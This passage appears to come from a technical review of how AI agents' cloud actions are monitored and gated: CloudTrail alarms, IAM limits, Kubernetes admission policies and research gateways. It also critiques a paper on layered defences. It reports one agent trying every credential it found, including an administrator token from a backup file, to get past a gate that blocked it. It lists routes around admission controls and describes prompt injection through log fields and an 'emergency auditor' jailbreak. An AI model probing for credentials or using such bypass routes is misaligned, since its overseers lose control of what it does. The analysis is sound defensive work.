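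A company might have a language model read the logs, since people can't read thousands of records an hour. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that this allows prompt injection. CloudTrail copies file names and `userAgent` text exactly as the caller wrote them, so an intruder can put instructions to the model in a file name. They recommend separating caller-supplied text from the fields AWS supplies, and acknowledge that their own prototype doesn't fully do so.

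### Rules, sequences and unusual behaviour

The simplest detection method is a rule that matches one record. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deleted* raises an alarm when someone deletes a database. Its list of likely false alarms includes planned removals, short-lived test environments and "Terraform destroys". Grigorev's deletion would have triggered the alarm but also fitted that last category, so an analyst would have needed to know that the database was in use to recognize the alarm as real.

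Rules can also match changes that often come before a deletion. AWS blocks the deletion of a database that has deletion protection, so anyone deleting it must first turn the protection off. ManageEngine's rule *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* matches that change. The alarm is useful if hours pass before the deletion, but a script can make both calls within seconds.

A sequence rule matches several records in order. AWS's *Data Destruction* notes that intruders usually list a company's databases and snapshots before deleting them. That sequence doesn't distinguish intruders well from infrastructure code, because Terraform also queries every database it manages before it deletes one. A rule would be more selective if it looked for the same credential turning off a database's protection and then deleting the database within ten minutes. Any sequence rule must sort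 the records by time, since AWS doesn't put them in order within a file, and allow for late arrivals. It can't wait indefinitely, so it may miss a sequence if a record is badly delayed.

Other systems flag unusual behaviour. AWS can produce a special record when the calls that manage an account differ significantly from their normal pattern. A sudden run of a hundred deletions might stand out, but one deletion probably wouldn't.

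Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, score each call on eight signals, giving the most weight to the reputation of the source address, the time of day and the rate of calls. Their detector found 91.2% of simulated attacks, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct. It did worst against attackers who imitated the user's habits, finding 83.9% of those attacks.

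These figures are weak evidence about real accounts. The team invented all 8,500 records and labelled them by ranges of a risk score computed from the same eight signals, so the detector only had to reproduce that formula. Attacks also made up 15% of the records. If one record in 10,000 were an attack instead, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real at the same error rates.

A helpful agent that makes a mistake is even harder to detect this way than an imitator, because it runs on the developer's own computer, during the developer's working hours, with the developer's key. Since the key wasn't stolen, signals meant to identify a stolen credential are of little use.

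### Comparing the account with its code

Another approach compares the real resources with the declared code instead of examining individual calls. Engineers call any difference drift. `terraform plan` finds it only in resources listed in the state file. Some commercial products scan the whole account instead. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes constant API calls and can exceed the provider's rate limits.

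Their own system, NSync, uses CloudTrail to find out what changed and then edits the Terraform code to match. It works in four steps:

1. It discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts at the same change.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and identifies the resource. This takes some knowledge of AWS. `CreateTags`, for example, sounds like a creation but updates a resource that already exists.
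3. NSync groups the labels by resource and works out the net result. If someone attached a disk and later detached it, the two cancel out.
4. An agent edits the Terraform code. It checks each attempt against a read-only report of the remaining differences and reviews its own edits, without applying anything to the account.

The first step removes nearly all recorded events. In the largest test project, a case averaged 3,736 events, of which about eight changed something.

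The team tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which they deployed on AWS. An edit counted as correct if `terraform plan` afterwards proposed nothing except adding the new resources to the state file. NSync succeeded on 80% of single attempts, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given three attempts per case, NSync produced at least one correct edit in 97% of cases and the general agent in 71%. An operator would benefit from the extra attempts only by recognising which one was correct. NSync also processed about a third less text than the general agent.

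Both agents received the recorded changes, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the log contributed. On one project, the team left out the steps that condense the log. Accuracy stayed at 98% over three attempts, but the agent processed 29% more text. Without the report of remaining differences, accuracy fell to 60%. The log was therefore usable for finding changes, but much of NSync's lead came from feedback about the account's current state.

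NSync treats every change it finds as one to keep. If an agent has opened a firewall to the whole internet, NSync would add the open firewall to the Terraform code, and later plans would preserve it. Terraform by default proposes to reverse the change, which closes the firewall but could also undo an engineer's emergency repair. Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reversing a change to future work. Until then, a team could use the list of net changes from the third step as an alert and have a person decide which ones to keep.

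The method also depends on a complete log. Yang and colleagues write that the providers' audit services record all changes to infrastructure, but AWS says it delivers events to CloudTrail on a "best effort" basis. An occasional comparison with the real resources would catch changes missing from the log.

### Delivery delay and a nine-second deletion

A monitor that reads logs can't raise an alarm until the record arrives. AWS says it delivers log files about five minutes after an API call on average, but it doesn't guarantee this. Its page on the database service still gives the older figure of 15 minutes.

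In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured how long CloudTrail records took to arrive in the accounts of his company, Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within just over five minutes. The slowest took over 16 hours. He suspected from the pattern that CloudTrail collects records for five minutes after the first one and then writes them all to a file. In a region with little activity, nearly every record took the full five minutes, so an unusual action in a rarely used region may take the longest to notice.

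Amazon EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs, should be faster. Once the customer has set up a trail, AWS can send CloudTrail records to EventBridge, where a rule can start a program that responds. AWS calls this "real-time" but gives no figure. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge announces up to 94% improvement in end-to-end latency* (2024) puts the delay within EventBridge at 129 milliseconds, excluding the time a record takes to get there. Manivannan and Alharthi's system receives its records this way and took four to five minutes to finish a report, mostly because of a waiting period in its settings.

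| Route | Delay | Compared with nine seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Log file, AWS's typical average | About 5 minutes | 33 times as long |
| Log file, average measured by Cox | About 2.5 minutes | 17 times as long |
| EventBridge, up to the finished report by Manivannan and Alharthi's system | 4 to 5 minutes | 27 to 33 times as long |

Crane said the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. It happened on Railway, not AWS, but with any of these delays, the alarm would have come after the volume was deleted.

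Even an instant log wouldn't have solved the problem, because CloudTrail's time field gives the moment when AWS completed the request. A database may then spend several minutes in the "deleting" state, but Paws' *Deletes a previously provisioned DB instance*, a page for programmers who use AWS from the R language, warns that nobody can cancel or reverse the deletion once it has begun.

An alarm can still stop later requests. If a program cancels the agent's credential 30 seconds into a ten-minute `terraform destroy`, AWS refuses the remaining deletions. But Terraform deletes a resource before the ones it depends on, and a database usually depends on the network around it. Terraform would therefore probably delete the database early, and the alarm might come too late to save the data.

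### Harms that a late alarm can limit

The value of an alarm depends on how much of the harm it can still prevent. The harm done before the response is roughly the harm per minute multiplied by the number of minutes it takes for the record to arrive, a rule to match it, and someone or something to respond. If an agent is copying 1,000 GB of files to an outsider at 1 GB per minute, and those steps take ten minutes in total, the outsider gets 10 GB, or 1% of the files. The alarm works only if the company has turned on data events for the bucket, because a default trail doesn't record file downloads.

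Watching logs can limit the damage from repeated changes. If an agent stuck in a loop starts a new server every minute, an alarm after ten minutes limits the waste to about ten servers. Log monitoring also suits insecure settings, because they usually do no harm until someone exploits them. If a monitoring program closes a public database port within a minute, outsiders have little time to find it. However, if an attacker tricked the agent into opening the port, the attacker may already be waiting to connect.

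If code deletes a resource immediately or sends a password to an outsider, the damage may already be done when the first event is logged. The log can then help only with the response. After a deletion, Elastic advises revoking the caller's keys and checking for a final snapshot or an automated backup. After a password leak, the owner can use the log to see which resources someone accessed with the password and decide what else to check.

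A provider can make these alarms far more useful by delaying deletion. Railway's API now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume, so an alarm that arrives five minutes late still leaves the owner nearly two days to cancel. AWS similarly waits at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key.

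## Checking each call at the cloud interface

CloudTrail records a deletion only after AWS has accepted it. A check before then can stop the deletion before anything changes. At that point, AWS already has the decrypted request, with the operation, the resource and the caller's identity, which is most of the information that the log will contain. The provider makes some of these checks itself. A company can add its own in a Kubernetes cluster or in a gateway, a program between the agent and the provider.

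### Credentials for one task

AWS refuses any request that the caller's credential doesn't permit. Administrators write the permissions as statements like this one:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:eu-west-1:111122223333:db:orders-copy"
}
```

The last line identifies one database in one account. An agent with only this permission can delete `orders-copy` but not `orders`. A permission like this could have protected the originals at DataTalks.Club, but someone would first have had to work out which identifiers belonged to the duplicates, for instance from their creation times in AWS.

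A company doesn't need a new role for every task. Software can request a temporary session under an existing role and attach a session policy, a list of permissions for that session alone. If R is the set of requests that the role permits and P the set that the session policy permits, the session can make only the requests in both:

C = R ∩ P

A session policy can narrow a broad role but can't widen it. This leaves aside permissions that a resource's own policy grants. The harness or a gateway should start the session, because an agent that starts its own could leave the session policy out.

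These sessions last at least 15 minutes, so their expiry wouldn't interrupt a nine-second deletion. But it would have made a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS useless.

Narrow permissions are harder to write for new resources. A server that doesn't exist yet has no identifier, so the policy has to identify it by other attributes, such as region or label. Terraform also needs permission to read everything it manages, and a missing permission can stop an apply halfway. To avoid these problems, teams may be tempted to grant more access than a task needs.

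### Deletion protection, delays and backups

Deletion protection is a setting on the resource, so it applies to every caller. With it on, `terraform destroy` would have failed to delete Grigorev's database, though it could still have deleted the servers that used it.

Stopping an agent from turning the protection off first is awkward because AWS uses the same operation, `ModifyDBInstance`, to turn off protection and to enlarge a database. An agent with permission to resize a database may therefore also be able to turn off its protection.

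A delay before deletion, like Railway's, is less reliable if the caller can skip it. AWS's Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, normally keeps a deleted secret for 30 days, but the caller can request immediate deletion. An agent might do this without meaning harm, because the secret's name can't be reused until the waiting period ends.

When AWS deletes a database, it keeps any manual snapshots, but an agent with broad credentials can delete those too. It's safer to copy the backups to a second account where the agent's credentials have no permissions. Railway's off-site copies served this purpose for PocketOS.

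### One deletion request in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets the owner of a cluster add rules of its own. Suppose an agent runs `kubectl delete namespace shop`. Kubernetes describes how the cluster's API server handles such a request:

1. The server authenticates the caller, for example from a token, and obtains a user name. If it can't, it returns error 401.
2. The server checks whether this user may perform the action `delete` on the namespace `shop`. If no permission covers the request, it returns error 403.
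3. Admission controllers, pieces of code that can reject or modify a request, examine it. A single rejection is final.
4. The server saves the change in the cluster's database, and the deletion begins.

The permission check in step 2 uses names, whereas an admission controller can also use the object's contents. Admission controllers don't act on requests that only read, so they can't stop an agent from reading a password.

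Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a form of policy as code that runs inside the API server, without a separate service. The following rule, adapted from a Kubernetes example, refuses to delete a namespace that carries the label `env: production`:

```
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["DELETE"]
    resources: ["namespaces"]
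validations:
- expression: >-
    !has(oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
    !('env' in oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
    oldObject.metadata.labels['env'] != 'production'
  message: "This namespace is in production"
```

In a deletion, `oldObject` is the existing namespace and `object` is empty, according to the Kubernetes documentation. A rule that used `object` by mistake would cause an error on every deletion, and the policy's failure setting would determine whether the cluster refused or allowed the request. The policy also has no effect until an administrator adds a binding, a separate Kubernetes object that puts it into force.

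This rule allows the deletion if the namespace has no label. A stricter version would allow deletion only with a label such as `disposable: true`. An agent that can edit labels could get past either version in two calls, so the policy must also cover label changes. The rule also can't check how many databases `shop` contains, because it receives only the namespace's record.

An agent with an administrator's credential can delete the policy itself. Ordinary admission policies can't prevent this. Kubernetes doesn't apply them to changes in admission policies, because a faulty policy could then block its own repair. Kubernetes (2026) introduced an experimental alternative in version 1.36, in which the API server loads policies from files on its own disk. Nobody can remove these policies through the API, and they can protect ordinary policies from deletion. They also apply from the moment the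 server starts, before anyone could create a policy through the API. Customers of managed Kubernetes services usually can't change these files or turn on experimental features, so for now the feature mainly suits teams that run their own clusters.

### KedgeFlow: permission for one exact action

Most cloud providers don't let customers apply their own admission rules to every API call. A company can get a similar effect by giving the credential to a gateway instead of the agent. Unlike a simple credential broker, the gateway must also decide which requests to forward.

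He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, set out a detailed design of this kind. Their main example is draining a node, which means moving the applications off a machine in a cluster so that someone can repair or remove it. An approved drain goes through six steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal that fixes the action, the node and the version of the node's record that the agent has read.
2. An admission service outside the agent's control compares the proposal with policy and with evidence such as monitoring data or a person's review. A statement by the agent that someone has approved the drain doesn't count.
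3. If the proposal passes, a trusted service issues a grant, a signed permission that covers this caller, action, node and version until a set time.
4. The agent sends the request and the grant to the gateway. The gateway compares them field by field and then claims the grant's single allowance by marking it as used in a shared database.
5. The gateway obtains a credential for the target, checks that the policy hasn't changed since, and dispatches the request.
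6. The gateway records the outcome as far as it knows it. The allowance stays used, whatever happened.

He and Yu want to prevent three failures, each of which can occur even when someone has approved the original action. In the first, an agent has permission to drain a test node but substitutes a production database node in the request. The target does not match the signed grant, so the gateway refuses the request before it claims anything.

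The second failure occurs when two of the agent's tasks present the same grant at the same moment. If two gateways each kept their own list of used grants, both could accept it. KedgeFlow's gateways share one database, and a claim succeeds only if it changes the grant from unused to used in a single indivisible step, so only one claim can succeed. This protection depends on nobody restoring the database from an old backup, which could make used grants valid again.

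In the third case, the gateway sends the request and the connection fails before the answer arrives, so the node may or may not have drained. Repeating a drain is usually harmless, but repeating a request for ten servers could produce twenty. KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown and refuses a retry under the same grant. The agent can't get a new grant until somebody finds out from the target what happened. If the target can't supply that information, the case may stay unresolved.

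### What the KedgeFlow tests covered

He and Yu tested the single-use rule by having either 32 or 128 callers compete for each allowance, in batches of 1, 8 and 32 allowances. Across 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the database refused the other 6,478. The callers only tried to claim permission and sent nothing to a target. In a separate test, 32 simultaneous calls through the gateway produced one drain and 31 refusals.

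Twelve scripted scenarios covered attacks and failures. The gateway refused calls that had a forged grant, a changed target or a grant meant for another gateway. In the lost-response scenario, the target carried out the drain and then returned an error. A second call with a new request number failed because the first had already used the allowance.

In another scenario, a deliberately lax policy approved an undesirable drain. The grant was valid, the gateway claimed it once, and the target carried out the drain. KedgeFlow worked as designed, since it enforces admission decisions but cannot check whether they are sound.

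The whole evaluation, including the three copies of the shared database, ran on one workstation. The target was a stand-in program that checked the node's version and made the change under one lock, which a real provider may not do. Scripts replaced the admission service and the compromised agent, so the tests didn't measure how well admission would judge real proposals. He and Yu also didn't test a crash halfway through a request or the loss of part of the database. The results are good evidence that the claiming mechanism works under competition, but they reveal little yet about how a production system would behave.

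### Checking against the current state of the account

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) is an earlier system that focuses on deciding whether to allow an action. The agent proposes an action, and OpenKedge checks it against policy and live data, including AWS's own inventory of how resources relate. If OpenKedge approves the proposal, it issues a short-lived AWS credential limited to the approved action and resource.

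He and Yu tested OpenKedge on two simulated outages. In the first, an agent proposed shutting down a server that it judged to be unused, but other systems depended on it. OpenKedge found the dependencies in the inventory and blocked the shutdown. In the second, an agent proposed shrinking a cluster during peak traffic, and OpenKedge blocked the change because too little capacity would have remained. An ordinary permission check would have allowed both actions because the agent was authorized to make such changes.

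The two cases illustrate the idea but don't measure its reliability. The paper gives neither the number of attempts in each case nor a false-block rate. OpenKedge also needs the relevant fact to be in its data, and a nightly job that reads a database from another company's servers might well be missing from the inventory. People have to write the rules by hand, a limitation He and Yu acknowledge. Speed seems a smaller concern, since a policy decision took 11 milliseconds on average.

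A decision based on live data can also go out of date before the request arrives. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShiftGuard, a test for comparing guards against this problem. It covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. After the agent reads a record, another program changes something, and the guard must decide whether to still allow the agent's action.

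In one case, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot (put it into use). It has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its record is at version 17.

| Change before the agent's write | Guard that blocks after any change | Guard that compares versions | Guard that rechecks the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone adds an audit entry, version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
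| A note changes elsewhere, still version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. The team ran 3,520 scripted trials per guard on a PostgreSQL database that stood in for the infrastructure. The change was harmless in 1,600 of those trials.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
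| Blocks after any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Compares versions | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Rechecks the conditions | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The team chose the mix of changes, so the 80% doesn't estimate how often a version check would obstruct real work. The share of safe outcomes also includes cases where the other program had already produced the desired result.

Version checks let some unsafe writes through when the model supplied the version number. Zheng's team replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models, and 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and a dangerous change had just raised the record to 18, the guard found a match and allowed the write. When the check used the version number that the software had recorded at the time of the read, no unsafe writes occurred.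 A harness should therefore fill in the version number itself.

The check and the write also have to be one step. When the guard first checked the conditions and then sent an ordinary write, a change forced between the two steps made 45.5% of all trials unsafe, the same as with no guard. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. AWS's call for deleting a database has no field for a condition, so a gateway in front of it can only check first and then send the request. A change will rarely land in that short gap by accident, but someone who knows about the gap could try to exploit it.

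Blocked agents often try again. When no retry was safe, agents still retried in 48.2% of cases if the message said only that the version had changed and they could read only an out-of-date copy. They retried in 1.6% of cases if the message gave the failed condition and its current value. A gateway can easily supply these details because it has just made the comparison. The figures come from small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

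### Routes around the gate

A check at the interface protects a resource only if every route to that resource passes through the check. A gateway would not have protected PocketOS if the agent could still find the old token and send its request straight to Railway. A company that adopts a gateway therefore has to find and cancel the other credentials that can change the same resources. On AWS, it can also block changes to production that don't come from the gateway's network address.

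He and Yu tried three direct calls to their mock target, and the target rejected all three. Those tests cover only the routes the researchers thought of, and the test program had access to the real credential.

Kubernetes has several known routes around its admission controllers. According to the Kubernetes project, someone with direct access to the cluster's database can change any object in it without an admission check or an audit log entry. Each node also runs a program called the kubelet, whose own API can run commands inside containers. The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` looks read-only but is enough to run these commands. The kubelet also starts any pod described in a particular folder on the node, even if that pod fails admission.

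An agent with AWS credentials can also delete the rented machine on which a cluster node runs, and that request never reaches the Kubernetes API server. Commands sent directly to a database bypass the cloud provider's checks and a gateway for cloud calls, so the database needs its own permissions.

### Rules that leave something out

The policy must also be right. The lax KedgeFlow policy was obviously wrong, but omissions are harder to notice. Zheng's team tested ShiftGuard's best guard on five added hazards that its conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval or a new job that depended on a file due for deletion. The guard let all five through in every trial because it checks only the facts that someone has listed as relevant. The cruder version check stopped three of them, since the record's version had changed.

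Neither guard stopped the other two hazards, because the change was in a different record from the one the agent wanted to alter. To repair the file case, the team added a condition that no job may depend on the file. This worked if the other program had finished registering its job, but it failed in all 100 trials in which the registration and the deletion overlapped, because the deletion was still using an earlier view of the data. The repair succeeded only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so the program that registered jobs also had to change, even though it never deleted anything.

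### Two approved drains

He and Yu describe a similar case in infrastructure. A service runs on three healthy nodes and needs two. Agent A asks to drain the first node, and agent B asks to drain the second. Each request is reasonable while three nodes are running, so admission approves both. If both drains then go ahead, one node is left and the service fails.

None of KedgeFlow's checks prevents this. Both agents send exactly what they proposed, and each uses its own grant once. Comparing versions doesn't help either, since draining the first node doesn't change the second node's record. According to He and Yu, the two drains would need a shared reservation, which KedgeFlow doesn't yet have.

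Kubernetes has one for its own pods, in the form of the disruption budget. `kubectl drain` doesn't delete pods directly. It requests an eviction for each one, and the server checks the budget first. The article *kubernetes evictions* explains that the server keeps a counter of the disruptions still allowed and lowers it in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the last one. Suppose each node runs one pod of the service:

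| Event | Pods available | Disruptions still allowed | Server's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drains | 3 | 1 | – |
| A asks to evict the first pod | 2 | 0 | 200, allowed |
| B asks to evict the second pod | 2 | 0 | 429, try later |
| A replacement for the first pod is ready | 3 | 1 | – |
| B asks again | 2 | 0 | 200, allowed |

Both drains eventually succeed, and the service never has fewer than two pods available. If the remaining nodes have no room for a replacement, B has to wait until somebody adds capacity.

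The budget has the same two weaknesses as other checks at the interface. First, it covers only one route, and Kubernetes' *Disruptions* warns that deleting pods directly bypasses it. An agent whose eviction is stuck might even find this method in the documentation, because Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* suggests waiting and then deleting the pod directly. To prevent this, an administrator can give the agent permission to evict pods but not to delete them or the deployment that manages them. Second, somebody has to create the budget, because without one the server allows every eviction.

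Li and colleagues, who described the two agents in conflict over one virtual machine, propose a system called CloudWeaver for cloud resources in general. It intercepts API calls from all agents and keeps a shared map of resources and their dependencies. Before it forwards a call, it locks the resources the call would affect and reserves any limited capacity, such as processors under a quota. If the call conflicts with another agent's work, CloudWeaver holds or rejects the call and reports what the other agent is trying to do.

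In a test with six Azure calls from three sessions, sending the calls one at a time took 33.0 seconds. Sending each call as soon as it was ready took 18.3 seconds, but Azure rejected one of two calls that changed the same network. CloudWeaver sent those two one after the other, and all six calls succeeded in 25.6 seconds. The test didn't include a service that needs a minimum number of nodes. CloudWeaver could perhaps treat the one node that the service can spare as capacity to reserve, but a provider has no record of how many nodes an application needs, so somebody would have to enter that number.

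## How the methods compare on the same actions

Most of the examples so far suited the method under discussion, so a fairer comparison applies every method to the same actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent controls and conclude that where a control acts determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

### Five actions and four methods

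Suppose an agent works on a Linux machine with a valid AWS credential. The static check reads configuration files, Terraform plans and the text of commands. The system-call monitor can block operations but can't decrypt traffic. The logs are CloudTrail with its default settings and a Linux audit log with rules for file deletions. The cloud-interface check is either a permission rule at AWS or a gateway that every AWS request must pass through.

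Each cell shows, in order, whether the method receives or records the action, whether it can identify which operation affects which resource, and whether it can stop the action before the harm is done.

| Action | Static check | System calls | Logs | Cloud-interface check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `terraform destroy` deletes a database | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / no / yes | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / yes |
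| A script deletes the database through the API | Sometimes / sometimes / sometimes | Only as encrypted traffic / no / only by blocking AWS entirely | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / yes |
| A script deletes local files | Sometimes / sometimes / sometimes | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / no | No / no / no |
| A Terraform file makes a storage bucket public | Yes / yes / yes | Only as encrypted traffic / no / only by blocking AWS entirely | Yes / yes / sometimes | Yes / yes / yes |
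| A script sends a password to an outsider's server | Sometimes / sometimes / sometimes | Yes / partly / yes | No / no / no | No / no / no |

Three of the four methods can stop `terraform destroy`. The system-call monitor does so crudely, by refusing to start Terraform with that argument. The static check has an advantage over a gateway because the plan lists all the deletions together, while a gateway receives them one at a time. A gateway rule that allows at most five deletions an hour therefore lets five through before it blocks any, and the database may be among them.

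When a script deletes the same database directly, there is no plan to check. A static check can still find the call in a short Python script, but not in a compiled program. The request is already encrypted when it reaches the kernel, though probes like those in Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight would make some scripts' requests readable. The interface check works as well as before, because AWS receives the same request either way.

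When code deletes a local file, the kernel always receives the request with the file's path and can refuse it. AWS receives nothing unless the file is in a bucket mounted as a folder, in which case the deletion also sends a request to AWS.

The static check works best on the public bucket, since scanners have rules for this setting. If the agent changes the bucket through the API instead, the check does no better than on the scripted deletion. Making a bucket public is the only action in the table for which a log alarm can arrive in time, because outsiders may take longer than five minutes to find the bucket.

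The stolen password is the hardest case. Kernel monitoring can show that a process read a secret file and then opened a connection, but not that the data it sent contained the password. AWS isn't involved until somebody uses the password, unless the script uploads it to AWS. Even then, if the script uses an outsider's bucket and key, the record goes to the outsider's account.

A "yes" answer doesn't mean that a method can tell whether the user wanted the action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* separates actions that are always forbidden from those that depend on the user's request. Dropping a production database, for example, is always forbidden, and any method that can identify the action can apply that rule. Deleting records is right if the user asked the agent to clean up test data, but wrong if the user asked for a report. To judge these request-dependent actions, any check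 outside the harness needs a copy of the user's request. When the available information doesn't settle the matter, the specification calls for holding the action until more arrives.

### Two partial views

The table suggests pairing a method that interprets the action with one the agent can't bypass. *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating system design for agents, argues for this combination. A tool can pass a check on its arguments and then start other programs that do something else. A kernel monitor would catch those programs, but it can't distinguish a file write based on sound reasoning from one an attacker prompted. AgentKernel therefore uses a check on the tool call to determine which system calls the tool may make, and the kernel enforces that list on the tool and any programs it starts.

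This would stop a tool from secretly deleting local files, but not from deleting a remote database over a connection that the list allows.

AARM rates a kernel monitor's resistance to bypass as "very high" and a gateway's as "high", but it presents no measurements. The kernel monitor's rating applies to programs on the monitored machine. If the agent asks a tool server on another machine to delete the database, the monitored kernel handles only the request to that server.

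*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the interface check. It tested four coding agents, in some runs with a gate that refused destructive calls. In one run, an agent tried to use an administrative function that purged a calendar. The gate refused seven times, even though the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. At PocketOS, such a check on Railway's API would have stopped the deletion regardless of what the token allowed.

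The seven attempts appeared in the gate's log but not in the log of the service behind it. A company that uses such a gate therefore has to monitor the gate's log, or it will miss the warning. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. With no gate and a neutral rules file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These events are too rare to show how much harm the gate prevented.

### A test of three layers together

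Mesioye, Adeduro and Oluwagbemi (2026), in *Defending AI Sentinels*, combined several of these methods and tested them on infrastructure. Their "AI Sentinel" is an agent that turns a request in plain language into infrastructure code. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023. Each request had to pass three layers:

1. A classifier, trained on 20,000 labelled examples, reads the prompt and blocks it if the estimated probability of malicious intent exceeds 95%.
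2. The agent writes the code, which runs in a sandbox. LocalStack imitates AWS, eBPF probes record system calls, and Open Policy Agent applies rules to the events.
3. The scanners tfsec and Checkov examine the code.

The team wrote its own benchmark, ARB-AIOps, with 1,000 adversarial prompts and 500 harmless requests, such as enlarging a server group. Some adversarial prompts give orders directly or in encoded form. Others are jailbreaks, which try to get the model to break its rules. For example, one tells the agent to act as an emergency auditor and delete every storage bucket without a certain label. The rest ask for an insecure configuration in ordinary business language, such as a transfer bucket with "rapid unrestricted access for external agents".

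| Attack | Prompts | Stopped by the classifier | Stopped by the sandbox | Stopped by the scanners | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 400 | 394 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | 300 | 293 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Insecure configuration | 300 | 18 | 269 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 705 (70.5%) | 280 (28.0%) | 13 (1.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The team compared this 0.2% with the attack success rates against three simpler defences: 68.2% for a keyword filter, 45.1% for a model trained to resist attacks, and 32.5% for static policy alone. Without any defence, all 1,000 attacks succeeded.

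### Does the test show that kernel monitoring is superior?

Mesioye and colleagues conclude that kernel monitoring is technically superior to static policies and to emulating the cloud's API. Their experiment can't support this, because they never tested the kernel probes alone, the emulated cloud without the probes, or any defence based on logs. They argue that the probes react faster than a program that reads logs, which is probably true, but speed doesn't help if the event a monitor records leaves out the important fact.

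The number of attacks each layer stopped can't replace those tests, because a layer can stop only the attacks that reach it. Only 15 reached the scanners, which stopped 13 of them, while static policy alone stopped 675 of the full 1,000. If the scanners are about as capable as that policy, the published totals are consistent with scanners able to stop anywhere from 13 to 293 of the 295 attacks that got past the classifier. The sandbox may therefore have been essential for anywhere from none to all of the 280 attacks credited to it. The scanners could probably have caught many of the 269 insecure configurations, since such tools look for problems like public buckets and missing encryption.

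It's also doubtful that the kernel probes caught those 269. To show the probes' value, the paper describes an attempt to attach a cloud role, which a probe reported as a `sys_iam_attach` violation, but Linux has no such system call. A program attaches a role or a permission policy by sending a request to the cloud API, which the kernel handles as a write to a network connection, like the database deletion in the earlier trace. LocalStack accepts unencrypted requests, so a probe could have read them inside the sandbox. The paper doesn't describe any code that does this, and such code wouldn't work on the encrypted requests Terraform sends to the real AWS.

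The published rules support the same conclusion. One blocks connections to outside addresses and uses `connect`, a real system call. The others depend on the contents of a permission policy or the labels on a cloud resource, which are available in the emulated cloud but not normally in the kernel. None of the rules mentions public buckets or encryption, so either the team used additional rules or something else blocked those configurations. Most likely, the emulated cloud supplied the information and the policy engine made the decision. If so, the result is evidence in favor of checking API calls.

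Like the Kubernetes label rule in the previous section, the deletion rule doesn't protect unlabelled resources, which are the ones the emergency auditor orders the agent to delete.

Several of the paper's numbers don't agree with each other:

- The F1 score of the whole system is 0.990 in the abstract, 0.996 in one set of results and 0.994 in another.
- The baseline that resists attacks is Llama 2 with extra training in one passage and Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, in another.
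- The paper says that the classifier found 98.5% of attacks, but it stopped only 705 of 1,000. The higher figure matches the 394 of 400 prompt injections, so it may describe only those.
- The keyword filter stopped 318 attacks with a reported precision of 0.352, meaning that 35.2% of the prompts it blocked were attacks. It would then have blocked about 585 harmless prompts, and the benchmark has only 500.

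The last problem also affects the comparison with static policy. The same calculation implies that static policy alone blocked about 290 harmless prompts, while the combined system, with a precision of 0.991, blocked about nine. But a harmless request must also pass the static layer in the combined system, so the combined system can't block fewer harmless requests than that layer alone. Either the static baseline was much stricter than the third layer, or some of the figures are wrong. The paper gives no false-block rate for the whole system.

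The reported speed is also hard to believe. The three layers reportedly took 48.2 milliseconds on average, including about 14 for the classifier, which leaves about 34 to prepare a sandbox, run the infrastructure code and scan it. In *Shall We Approve?*, the snapshot and tracing alone added about half a second to an allowed command. The 100% success rate without a defence is surprising too. Terraform accepted only 37.1% of GPT-4o's answers on IaC-Eval, and Llama 2 7B is a much weaker model, so some of those successes may not have been working deployments.

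The classifier's weakness against requests for insecure configurations is a fairly reliable finding despite these limitations. It stopped 687 of the 700 injections and jailbreaks but only 18 of the 300 requests for insecure configurations. A request for a convenient transfer bucket doesn't read like an attack, and the danger appears only in the code or its effects. It is therefore reasonable to check the code or its effects as well as the prompt. The exact success rate of 0.2% is much less reliable, since the team wrote both the attacks and the defence and tested one old model.

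### How to run a fairer comparison

A better experiment would record every method's decision on every action, including actions that another method has already blocked. *Ajar* (2026) comes close to this for agent defences by giving several systems the same candidate tool calls and comparing their decisions.

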